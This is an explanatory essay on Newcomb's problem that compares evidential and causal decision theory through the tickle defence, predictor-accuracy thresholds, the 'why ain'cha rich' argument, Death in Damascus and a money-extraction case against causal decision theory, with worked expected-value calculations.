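The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, questions the defence's assumption that people know their own desires. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that is best given your actual beliefs and desires, and you could do so reliably without being able to say what they were. The post describes a variant in which the gene produces such an overwhelming desire to smoke that everyone with the gene smokes, and would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you mildly prefer to smoke. Abstaining would be excellent evidence that you don't have the gene, so under evidential decision theory you should abstain. The post does not insist that this case is coherent.

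It is also unclear when the metatickle is supposed to occur. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, held that the beliefs and desires that count are the ones you have at the end of deliberation, because you act on those. Ahmed similarly suggests that someone unaware of a desire to smoke would discover it as they became confident that they would smoke. The blog post contains what seems to be a good reply. While you are only fairly confident that you will smoke, smoking would still be further bad news. Once you are certain, it would no longer be further bad news, but by then you have already decided. Huttegger thinks Eells and Jeffrey were too casual about this, and that nobody can fully assess their argument without knowing where the final beliefs come from and what principles guide deliberation.

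*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) raises a different problem, using an example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other, and each believes that the other thinks much as he does. Each also believes that he might slip, choosing one act but performing the other, and that the two of them tend to slip in the same way. Slips don't come from beliefs or desires, so however well a prisoner knows his own mind, his act is still evidence of what the other does. Ahmed replies to such cases that you choose only what to *try* to do, and that trying isn't evidence of a slip.

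In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Elliott Sober defend the evidential theory with assumptions about rational deliberation rather than about how common causes work. They argue that if you expect your act to match the correlation however you deliberate, there is little point applying a theory of rational choice. Armendt replies that this is true only in extreme cases, and that a modest tendency to slip in one direction leaves plenty of room for rational choice. That seems right, although slips matter less in Newcomb's problem, where it is hard to take a second box by accident.

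### When the common cause affects how you decide

Neal's objection is more relevant to Newcomb's problem. He points out that a lesion could affect which decision rule people use without changing their desires. Suppose that everyone wants to smoke, wants even more to avoid cancer, and knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Some of them smoke and some don't, and interviews reveal no difference in their beliefs or desires. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a way of reasoning, such as causal decision theory, that leads them to smoke. Susan then has no special craving to notice, because everyone has the same craving.

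Ahmed considers it absurd that the lesion could work by influencing which decision theory people use. A realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories agree. Neal accepts this for the case Ahmed has in mind, but replies that we can just as easily imagine a population in which everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells objects that rational people would all use the correct rule, with or without the lesion. Neal answers that they would have to be infallible as well as rational. Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades after careful thought, so many of them must be using the wrong rule while believing it is right.

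Neal's story about the lesion is far-fetched, as he admits, but Newcomb's problem already has the same structure. Its rules specify that everyone wants money and everyone understands the set-up. If some players take one box and others take both, the difference must lie mainly in how they reason or how well they do it, and that is what a good predictor would have to detect. The tickle defence therefore can't rely on a difference in desires to make the record irrelevant. (Neal himself would still take both boxes, on causal grounds.)

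You might, however, notice how you reason before you choose. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for 30 years learns almost nothing about the prediction by taking both boxes, and is in much the same position as the student on the game show. Someone who has spent the afternoon changing their mind may learn what kind of reasoner they are only when they choose, so for them the predictor's record is still a reasonable guide to what is in the box.

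## Evidential decision theory: how accurate the predictor has to be

If the record does apply to you, evidential decision theory (EDT) turns it into a choice with a few lines of algebra. Call the visible sum *K* and the large sum *M*, and suppose that every extra dollar is worth the same to you. If you take one box, you get *M* with probability *R*. If you take both, you get *K* for certain, and *M* as well if the predictor was wrong about you. The two expected values are

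V(one box) = *R* × *M*

V(both boxes) = *K* + (1 − *R*) × *M*

and the first is larger whenever

*R* > 1/2 + *K*/(2*M*)

With the standard $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold accuracy is 0.5005. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out this figure themselves and saw no further problem. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

The threshold is so low because a million dollars is a thousand times as much as $1,000. An evidential decision theorist will give up the $1,000 as long as a full box is at least slightly more than 0.1 percentage points likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Sjölander writes the condition in this form, as a difference between two probabilities. It also covers predictors who are better with one group than the other. If *R*₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and *R*₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, you should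 take one box when

*R*₁ + *R*₂ > 1 + *K*/*M*

which is 1.001 for the standard sums. A predictor who is always right about one-boxers therefore needs to be right about only slightly more than one two-boxer in a thousand. By contrast, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone has an *R*₁ of 0 and an *R*₂ of 1. These add up to exactly 1, so the predictor falls short however many two-boxers it has been right about.

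### How short a record is enough

Suppose a stranger offers to play the game with you, and you think she is either guessing or 99% accurate whichever choice you make. You put the odds that she is 99% accurate at one in a million. Each correct prediction multiplies those odds by 1.98 (0.99 divided by 0.5). If *p* is your probability that she is 99% accurate, your probability that she is right about you is 0.5 + 0.49*p*. This passes 0.5005 once *p* is a little over 0.1%.

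After ten correct predictions in a row, *p* is about 0.09%, and two-boxing is still better by $93. After eleven, *p* is about 0.18%, and one-boxing is better by $794, even though you would still be more than 99.8% sure that she was guessing.

Changing the visible sum moves the threshold, and so the length of the run you would need to see.

| Visible sum (the large sum stays at $1,000,000) | Accuracy needed | Correct predictions in a row needed |
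|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5000005 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | 11 |
| $10,000 | 0.505 | 14 |
| $100,000 | 0.55 | 18 |
| $900,000 | 0.95 | 24 |

Some authors make the large sum only 100 or 10 times the visible one. Neal suggests that they may do this to make it more plausible that every dollar counts equally. The number of successes needed rises slowly because each success nearly doubles the odds.

These figures assume that skill and luck are the only possible explanations, and they no longer hold if you have even a small suspicion of fraud. Suppose you also see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the games are staged, and that in a staged game your choice tells you nothing about your own box. After eleven successes, one-boxing raises your expected share of the million by only about $590, which is less than the $1,000 you would give up. The gain stays below $980 however long the run, because more successes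 can't make skill more likely relative to staging. No run of successes could therefore justify one-boxing unless you ruled out fraud in some other way.

### Predictors who are right 60% of the time, and predictors who are never wrong

At an accuracy of 0.6, where Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. A one-boxer has a 40% chance of getting nothing, but dislike of that risk could explain Nozick's presumption only if everyone valued $1,000 at least about a third as much as $1 million. Someone who owed $1,000 to a dangerous person might, but most people don't.

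The political scientist William Riker similarly suggested, in a letter to Gardner, that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently. Nozick answered that they would then also disagree about ordinary gambles, which they need not do. Nozick's own presumption was probably a guess about how people react to an unimpressive predictor. As Neal points out, the usual argument from average returns applies just as well to a predictor that is right 51% of the time as to one that is right 95% of the time.

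By the 1990s Nozick had come to think that both arguments deserve some weight. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), he reasoned that even resolute two-boxers would take one box if the visible sum were $1, and that nearly all one-boxers would take both if it were $900,000, so nobody fully trusts either argument. The $900,000 case is weaker evidence than it looks, because EDT recommends both boxes there unless the predictor is more than 95% accurate. A one-boxer could therefore switch without doubting EDT. A two-boxer who switches when the visible sum is $1 is harder to explain, because taking both boxes still gets them $1 more whatever the opaque box contains.

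Nozick also asked in 1969 whether it should matter that a predictor is infallible and not just almost certain to be right. He thought it natural to argue for one box if the prediction is certain to be correct, but he doubted that a two-boxer would want the choice to depend on a minute chance of error. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, describes one-boxing against an infallible predictor as a widely held view. If the predictor cannot be wrong, nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing, so you seem to be choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,000. Many people who accept this argument for one-boxing still think that the slightest chance of error makes two-boxing right.

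Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to treat infallibility as special, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. EDT does not treat it as special. The advantage of one-boxing is (2*R* − 1) × *M* − *K*, so each percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000, whether accuracy rises from 60% to 61% or from 99% to 100%.

People often overvalue the last step to certainty. The economist Maurice Allais, whom Ahmed cites, gave the classic example in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. They will give up a lot to remove a 1% risk when that makes them certain of winning, but much less when it doesn't.

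Leslie also argues that the reasons for one-boxing don't suddenly vanish as the predictor becomes less accurate. He imagines a computer that models you and makes the same choices as you, except when its electricity supply occasionally fails. If these failures made it differ from you 8% of the time, you would hardly bet a million on one occurring this time, and Leslie sees no important difference if the errors come from a crude model instead. He also considers an actor who tries to copy your choices. Because the prizes are so unequal, he thinks you could have good grounds for the equivalent of one-boxing even if the actor failed 49% of the time. But in the actor's case your choice causes the match, so a two-boxer can accept Leslie's verdict there and reject it for a predictor.

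A track record alone could never justify applying an exception for infallible predictors, because no finite run of successes makes you certain of the next one.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One argument for EDT appeals to past winnings. Most one-boxers have left with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand, and everyone could have predicted this. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit gave an early version in 1972. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call it the best-known argument for EDT and base it on the fact that you can know in advance which choice has the better return. David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, reported in 1981 that one-boxers had taken to asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

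Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that one-boxers cannot simply argue that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return. They mean expected return as EDT calculates it, so the argument assumes that EDT is right. A better version starts from the fact that people who follow EDT end up richer, and claims that the best explanation is that EDT's advice is better.

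Two-boxers have another explanation, which Wells credits to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and which Lewis also accepted. One-boxers are richer because the predictor gave most of them a full box, and no two-boxer could have won a million from an empty box. Lewis called one-boxers "richly pre-rewarded" for being irrational.

Wells illustrates this with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but yesterday an observer looked at your eyes and put the million in the opaque box only if they seemed blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue makes $1,000,000 nearly every time and Green makes $1,000, but Blue would make $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done any better. If most blue-eyed people happened to take one box, one-boxers would be much richer on average, but it would still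 be foolish to copy them.

He then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property. With 1,000 people making each choice and 90% accuracy, the results would on average be as follows.

| | Have the property | Lack the property | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $0 each | $900,000 |
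| Two-boxers | 100 people, $1,001,000 each | 900 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

Although two-boxers do better within each column, one-boxers do better overall because more of them are in the first column. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, had already complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups when they should compare what one person would get from each choice. Wells therefore holds that you can infer rationality from wealth only if the people being compared had an equal opportunity to succeed.

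Bluecomb is a strong objection to arguing from wealth alone. It is less damaging to EDT, which recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb, as Wells acknowledges. You know the colour of your own eyes, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, which is the same reasoning as in the tickle defence. In the brain-scan case you don't know which column you are in, and your choice is evidence about it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore say that the overall averages are right when you don't know your column, and the column figures when you do. Two-boxers think the column figures are right in both cases, because you are in one column or the other and your choice can't change which.

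The dialogue *Riches and Rationality* shows how much the two sides have in common. The one-boxer agrees that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but still thinks she chose correctly. The two-boxer eventually decides that a rational person is one who tends to create wealth, whether or not they end up with more of it.

### Whether two-boxers had the opportunity

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, disputes the claim that two-boxers never had the chance to win the million. He starts with a story of the kind that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into debates about free will. In this one, Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones cannot choose to vote for McCain unless a certain pattern appears in his brain first, and if the chip detects that pattern, Black will make him vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones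 votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use these stories typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, even though Black never intervened.

Ahmed then turns this into a Newcomb problem. Jones can press a button that pays $1,000 or one that pays nothing. A particular brain pattern always comes before someone presses the second button, and if the chip detects it, Black adds $1,000,000 to the payout of whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses the first button and gets $1,000.

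If Black's plans deprived Jones of the opportunity to vote for McCain, they also deprived him of any opportunity to press the second button without getting the million. But nothing stopped him from pressing the second button, so he had an opportunity to get the million. He therefore can't excuse getting $1,000 instead by saying that he had no such opportunity.

A two-boxer could reply that your opportunities depend on what would have happened if you had chosen differently and the past had been the same. By that standard Jones had no opportunity to win the million, because the pattern had not appeared, but he did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black would not have intervened. Ahmed accepts this, and claims only that you can't hold the usual view of Frankfurt's stories and also excuse the two-boxer. That seems right, but a two-boxer could give up the usual view without much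 trouble.

Ahmed also mentions William MacAskill's moral version of the problem. The opaque box may contain a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the visible box contains a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame anyone who takes both, even if the opaque box was already empty. "I couldn't have saved them" is a harder excuse to make after taking the gum, though a firm two-boxer would say that taking it did the children no harm.

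Sjölander avoids the question of opportunity by asking which theory a government should teach if it wanted people to win more money. He assumes that people who learn causal decision theory will take both boxes and people who learn EDT will take one. Teaching EDT costs each person $1,000, so it raises their expected winnings only if it lowers the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing by more than 0.1 percentage points.

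A predictor who relies on people's age, sex and education from before the lessons would make the same forecasts whatever they had learned, so the new one-boxers would each be $1,000 poorer. A predictor who reads body language or brain activity might detect their new way of thinking, and the new one-boxers could then be far richer. Past winnings could look the same with either predictor, so the fact that one-boxers have been richer than two-boxers doesn't show that turning someone into a one-boxer would make them richer.

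### Paying not to look in the box

Wells also describes a variant called Viewcomb, in which you can look inside the opaque box for free before you choose, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether you will take one box or two.

A causal decision theorist looks in the opaque box and takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist who looked would also take both, because once you can see the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them. But they know this before looking, when they still regard two-boxing as a sign that the opaque box is empty. At 90% accuracy, they expect $101,000 if they look and $900,000 if they don't, so they will pay up to $799,000 not to look.

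Evidential decision theory can recommend paying most of a million dollars to avoid seeing what is in a box you are about to open. This is odd, and it conflicts with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs next to nothing.

An evidential decision theorist can answer that looking is not free here. Good's principle is most plausible when you learn only what you see by looking, but in Viewcomb the decision to look is bad news, because it shows that you are about to take both boxes. The $799,000 is also the advantage that EDT gives to one-boxing in the original problem. Anyone who accepts that figure there shouldn't be surprised that the price is the same here, and anyone who finds the price absurd probably already doubted the figure.

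Evidential decision theorists can add that, if the fee is small, they still usually leave with nearly $1,000,000, while causal decision theorists usually leave with $1,000. Wells agrees, and doesn't claim that Viewcomb turns the argument from riches against EDT. He notes that someone who looked and then took one box regardless would do even better, although everyone agrees that it makes no sense to take only a box you can see is empty.

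### A game with equal opportunities

Lewis looked for a case in which two-boxers could ask one-boxers why they weren't rich, and concluded that there wasn't one. Wells thinks he has found one. In his case, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that you must pay. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free gains you $1,000 on average, and buying it loses you $2,000, so there seems to be no reason to buy.

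Wells then adds a light and a predictor that forecasts whether you will buy the box. The predictor turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and the forecast is that you will take the box for free, and off if the box contains the bill and the forecast is that you will buy. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. You can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, EDT gives these expected results to someone who has looked at the light.

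| Light | Buy the box for $3,000 | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | Gain $3,000 | Gain $2,667 |
| Off | Lose $3,667 | Lose $4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If you buy, the predictor must have expected you to, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. If you take the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it contains the bill. Buying is therefore better news, and for similar reasons it is also better news when the light is off.

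An evidential decision theorist who looks will therefore buy the box whatever they see, and lose $2,000 on average. They can foresee this, so they instead pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which reduces their average loss to $1,000. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin is fair, so this difference isn't due to the causal decision theorist having better boxes.

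The case needs a very good predictor. Wells shows that it works at 99% accuracy, but with the sums of money he uses, it fails below about 96.8%, because an evidential decision theorist would then take the box for free after seeing the light and would have no reason to pay. EDT recommends one-boxing in the original problem at a much lower accuracy.

The main objection is that evidential decision theorists lose money only because they can't commit to a plan in advance. If they could write down "look, then take the box for free" and have someone else carry it out, EDT would tell them to do so, and they would do as well as anyone. Wells replies that causal decision theorists can't commit in this game either, and they still make money, so the inability to commit can't explain the difference. This reply seems good. An evidential decision theorist could still deny that losing money here is a sign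 of irrationality, but it would then be hard to keep arguing that two-boxers are irrational because they end up poorer. *Richness and rationality* defends the view, which Lewis also held, that the argument from riches cannot settle the dispute.

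## Causal decision theory: why the record usually makes no difference

Causal decision theory (CDT) needs only one probability in Newcomb's problem, your probability *p* that the opaque box is full. The predictor filled the box or left it empty before you chose, so you use the same *p* for both acts:

U(one box) = *p* × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

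Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so you don't need to know *p* to choose. Nozick's observer, who can see into the opaque box, would advise you to take both boxes whatever was in it.

The predictor's record still affects *p*. If *R* is the accuracy and *q* is your probability that you will end up taking one box, then, as Neal works out,

*p* = *qR* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *R*)

Suppose the predictor's accuracy, *R*, is 90%. If you have no idea what you will do, the probability *p* that the opaque box contains $1 million is 50%, so you expect $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both. As you become sure that you will take both, *p* falls to 10%, and these figures fall to $100,000 and $101,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, they would fall to $10,000 and $11,000. A better record lowers the amount a committed two-boxer expects to find in the opaque box, but the expected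 payoff from taking both boxes is always $1,000 higher than from taking one.

At 90% accuracy, evidential decision theory (EDT) also values two-boxing at $101,000, but it values one-boxing at $900,000 instead of $100,000. An evidentialist will object that nobody should expect $100,000 from one-boxing, since 90% of the people who do it find a million dollars. The causal theorist replies that you should expect $100,000 if someone whose box is probably empty, as yours is, left the $1,000 behind.

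### A game in which everyone gets the same prediction

Neal argues that any predictor who could exist today would have to rely on statistics about groups of people, so a good record would reflect common causes that influenced both your choice and those of the people the predictor had studied. He illustrates this with what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem.

In this version the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It has found out what fraction of some population, say the adults of Toronto, takes one box. If more than half do, it puts the million in every player's box, and otherwise it leaves those boxes empty. Suppose the players know that 80% of the population make the same choice, but not which choice.

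A player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and who considers herself a typical Torontonian, can learn something from her own choice. If she takes one box, her probability that most people do so, and hence that her box is full, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both boxes, the opaque box is 80% likely to be empty. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. For 1,000 players, the results would be as follows.

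| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| If most people take one box | 800 people, $1,000,000 each | 200 people, $1,001,000 each |
| If most people take both | 200 people, $0 each | 800 people, $1,000 each |

The two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers in either case, so no one-boxer can ask them "why ain'cha rich?" Yet the one-boxers had expected to be rich and the two-boxers to be poor, because each group took its own choice as a sign of what most people do.

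It is hard to know why a Torontonian's choice should match the majority's. Perhaps the climate affects how people think, or many Torontonians share some gene or have bought the same book. Neal considers it a great benefit of causal reasoning that the player doesn't have to work this out, because taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000 whatever the explanation.

An evidentialist can answer by imagining the same game in many cities, half with mostly one-boxers and half with mostly two-boxers. If you add the two rows of the table, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. As with Wells's brain-scan table, the evidentialist thinks these averages are what matter to a player who doesn't know which row she is in. Neal accepts similar arithmetic for pairs of embezzlers who can each cheat the other. He agrees that those who cooperate do better on average if they come from groups with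 different habits, but he replies that you have no control over which group you belong to.

Neal's voting example is harder for an evidentialist to answer. Suppose you care only about your own interests. Tolerant people tend to be liberal, and conscientious people tend to be conservative. You are both tolerant and conscientious, and you support the liberal candidate. You think other conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as you do, so your voting is evidence that many conservatives will vote too. Under EDT this is a reason to stay at home, and it could outweigh the small chance that your vote decides the election. The tickle defence may not help much here, because you already know that you are conscientious, and your choice is still evidence about how many people like you will vote.

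### The town of Norwegians and Italians

Neal then returns to the standard problem, with a separate prediction for each player, and supposes that the players live in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have all read *Peer Gynt*, while the Italians are mostly Catholic and have all read *The Divine Comedy*. The two groups also differ in what they eat, whom they are related to and perhaps how they reason. You know about these differences only vaguely, and you don't know whether the predictor uses church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores, but you know that the predictor is right 80% of the time.

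As you reach for both boxes, you think there is an 80% chance that the opaque box is empty. Reading *The Divine Comedy* or talking about predestination at church might have inclined you and your neighbours towards two-boxing. Neal thinks that if you knew the whole causal story, you would clearly see that you should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke in the smoking lesion case. Since this is true of every possible story, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which one is true. He suspects people find this harder to accept than the smoking verdict because Susan has only two possibilities to imagine, while the townspeople have an enormous number.

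The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010. He supposed that the predictor relies on a gene, and that you can take a test to find out which variant you have. You should take both boxes whichever variant the test shows, so Pollock concluded that you should also take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste of money.

Ahmed answers that the test, like looking into the box in Viewcomb, stops your choice from being a sign of what the box contains, so different acts can be rational before and after it. He says that assuming this change is irrelevant unless you have also learned something about causes would beg the question against EDT. An evidential decision theorist wouldn't pay for the test either. If the two variants are equally common and the predictor is 90% accurate, taking the test and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000 before subtracting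 the fee, compared with $900,000 for one-boxing without the test.

Ahmed seems to be right that neither argument refutes EDT. The step from "best whatever the causal story is" to "best when you don't know the story" uses the dominance principle again, which evidentialists reject when the act is evidence about which story is true. The town does weaken the impression that a good record must come from uncanny insight into you, but it applies only to predictors who use statistics. Neal thinks a predictor who simulated your thoughts would be a different case.

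### Death in Damascus

The record does not matter in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is better at every value of *p*. But in problems where no act dominates, a causal decision theorist has to estimate what the predictor expected.

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. According to the web page *Death in Damascus*, Gibbard and Harper cite a version from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, though the story is probably much older.

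Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. If the book is right 90% of the time and the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, he should think there is a 90% chance that Death will be there. CDT holds that probability fixed, so staying in Damascus seems to offer a 90% chance of survival and going to Aleppo only 10%. But if he therefore decides to stay, he should now expect Death in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better.

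*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, treats this instability as a serious flaw in the usual solutions. The instability arises only because the book is accurate. If the book were no better than a coin toss, the man could infer nothing from his plans about where Death was going, and he would have no reason to keep changing his mind. Under EDT, he has a 10% chance of survival in either city, so he has no preference between them.

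An act is ratifiable if CDT still recommends it once you are sure you will do it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that neither act is ratifiable in Death in Damascus.

Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* discusses an option that Ahmed added in 2014. For a small fee, the man can let a coin decide where he goes, and Death can't predict how it will land. This would cut his risk of dying from nearly 100% to 50%. But if he is completely undecided, CDT already puts his chance of survival at 50% in either city, so he seems to have no reason to pay for the coin.

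### A seller who fills the boxes you don't buy

In Death in Damascus, the man would probably die whichever city he chose. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a causal decision theorist could avoid any loss by declining an offer, but accepts it.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she expected him to buy nothing. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he can't choose at random.

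Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average he loses 25 cents:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Under EDT he therefore buys nothing. Under CDT he uses his probability that each box is full *before* taking his own choice into account. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first or second box, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. These add up to 1. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Together these come to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more, and buying that box seems to make a profit:

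0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The causal decision theorist therefore pays $1 for a box whose contents he values at $1.50 or more. Once he has bought it, he values the contents at only 75 cents, as a participant explains in the online discussion *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*

The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. A seller who fills one box at random is right about half the time, and she can profit from any accuracy above that by changing the prize. At 51% accuracy, she could put $2.02 in the box she expects him to leave. He would value at least one box at $1.01 or more and buy it. She would pay out 99 cents on average, for a profit of about a cent.

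Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer knows she will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he can forecast, so he expects to lose 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

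The seller's record therefore affects whether he pays the 20-cent fee on Monday, but on Tuesday he buys a box however accurate she is. If her accuracy is *R*, his average loss from buying a box is 3*R* − 2 dollars, so he will pay the fee whenever *R* is above about 73%.

### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

One reply is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, his box is full half the time and he gains 50 cents on average. But under standard CDT he never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better, so he will toss it only if the boxes look equally good. An extra cent in one box could be enough to make him buy that box instead. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she saw one.

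Some causal theorists add a rule that you should choose only ratifiable acts. This doesn't help when the buyer can't randomise, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy the first box, the second looks better, and if he is sure he will buy neither, both are probably full and he should buy one. If he can randomise, the only ratifiable option is to choose each box with 50% probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, and then no option is ratifiable.

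Other causal theorists recommend deliberating until your beliefs settle. Each time the buyer leans towards one box, he should lower his probability that it is full, which makes him lean back towards the other. Skyrms modelled this kind of process, which can end with the buyer equally inclined towards each box and treating his eventual choice as a matter of chance. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* describes Huttegger's theory of deliberation as an attempt to reconcile the causal and evidential verdicts in such problems.

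Schwarz points out that Skyrms's model becomes implausible when someone can predict how the indecision will end. The same objection seems to apply in the seller's case. A buyer who is evenly torn still values each box at $1.50 or more, so he buys one, and he loses money on average unless deliberation keeps the seller from predicting which one he will buy.

Neal thinks a rule against randomising may amount to a rule against using CDT. He imagines a button that switches your choice back and forth, and a hidden timer that makes the current choice final at a moment you can't foresee. If each choice looks worse as soon as you have made it, you will keep pressing the button, and the outcome will in effect be random. Neal makes this argument about a game of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance, in which the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, the transparent box is empty, and you must afterwards bet on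 whether the prediction was right. The four possible plans pay as follows.

| Plan | The predictor expected one-boxing | The predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

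Once you have taken your boxes, both CDT and EDT tell you to bet that the prediction was right if the predictor is more than 75% accurate. But each plan that ends with this bet pays $50 less than one of the other plans, whatever the predictor expected. Ahmed concludes that two-boxers can't use "you could have done better" as an argument for CDT, because it applies to them too. Neal answers that someone choosing among whole plans by CDT would keep switching between the two plans that bet the prediction was wrong, and that no predictor relying on statistics could foresee where they would stop. He raises the question of whether the same argument rules out the seller, but doesn't claim to have shown that it does.

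People who try to be unpredictable often fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The seller needs only a slight advantage of this kind. They also argue that the seller could predict the buyer perfectly if the buyer were a deterministic computer program and she had its code, and that it would be odd to conclude that no such program could follow CDT.

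A causal theorist could accept the loss, or say that nobody should judge a theory by such contrived cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer find neither response attractive, and call the seller's offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. They suggest a change that would keep two-boxing. The buyer could use several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judge each act by the least favourable set he considers reasonable. On one such set the first box is probably empty, and on another the second box is, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every set.

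## When a causal reasoner has grounds to take one box

The causal argument for two-boxing works only if you are almost certain that your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. A striking track record may make you less sure of this. It may also make you wonder whether the predictor is running a copy of you, or give you more reason to doubt causal decision theory (CDT) itself. Because $1 million is so much more than $1,000, even slight doubts like these can justify taking one box.

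### If your choice might affect the contents

Let *c* be your probability that your choice determines the contents, so that taking one box would fill the opaque box and taking both would leave it empty. If your choice has no such influence, the box is full with probability *p* whatever you do. With *K* for the visible sum and *M* for the large one, CDT gives

U(one box) = *c* × *M* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *M*

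U(both boxes) = *K* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *M*

The last terms are the same, so one-boxing is better whenever

*c* > *K*/*M*

which is 0.1% for the standard sums. Someone who is 99.8% sure that they can't influence the contents should still take one box, and on purely causal grounds.

Dilip Ninan (2006), in *Illusions of Influence in Newcomb's Problem*, uses this low threshold to explain why one-boxing is so appealing. Whatever the story stipulates, people may still faintly suspect that their choice makes a difference, and that would be enough to meet the threshold. This would also explain Nozick's remark that even resolute two-boxers would take one box if the visible sum were $1, since *c* would then need to be only one in a million.

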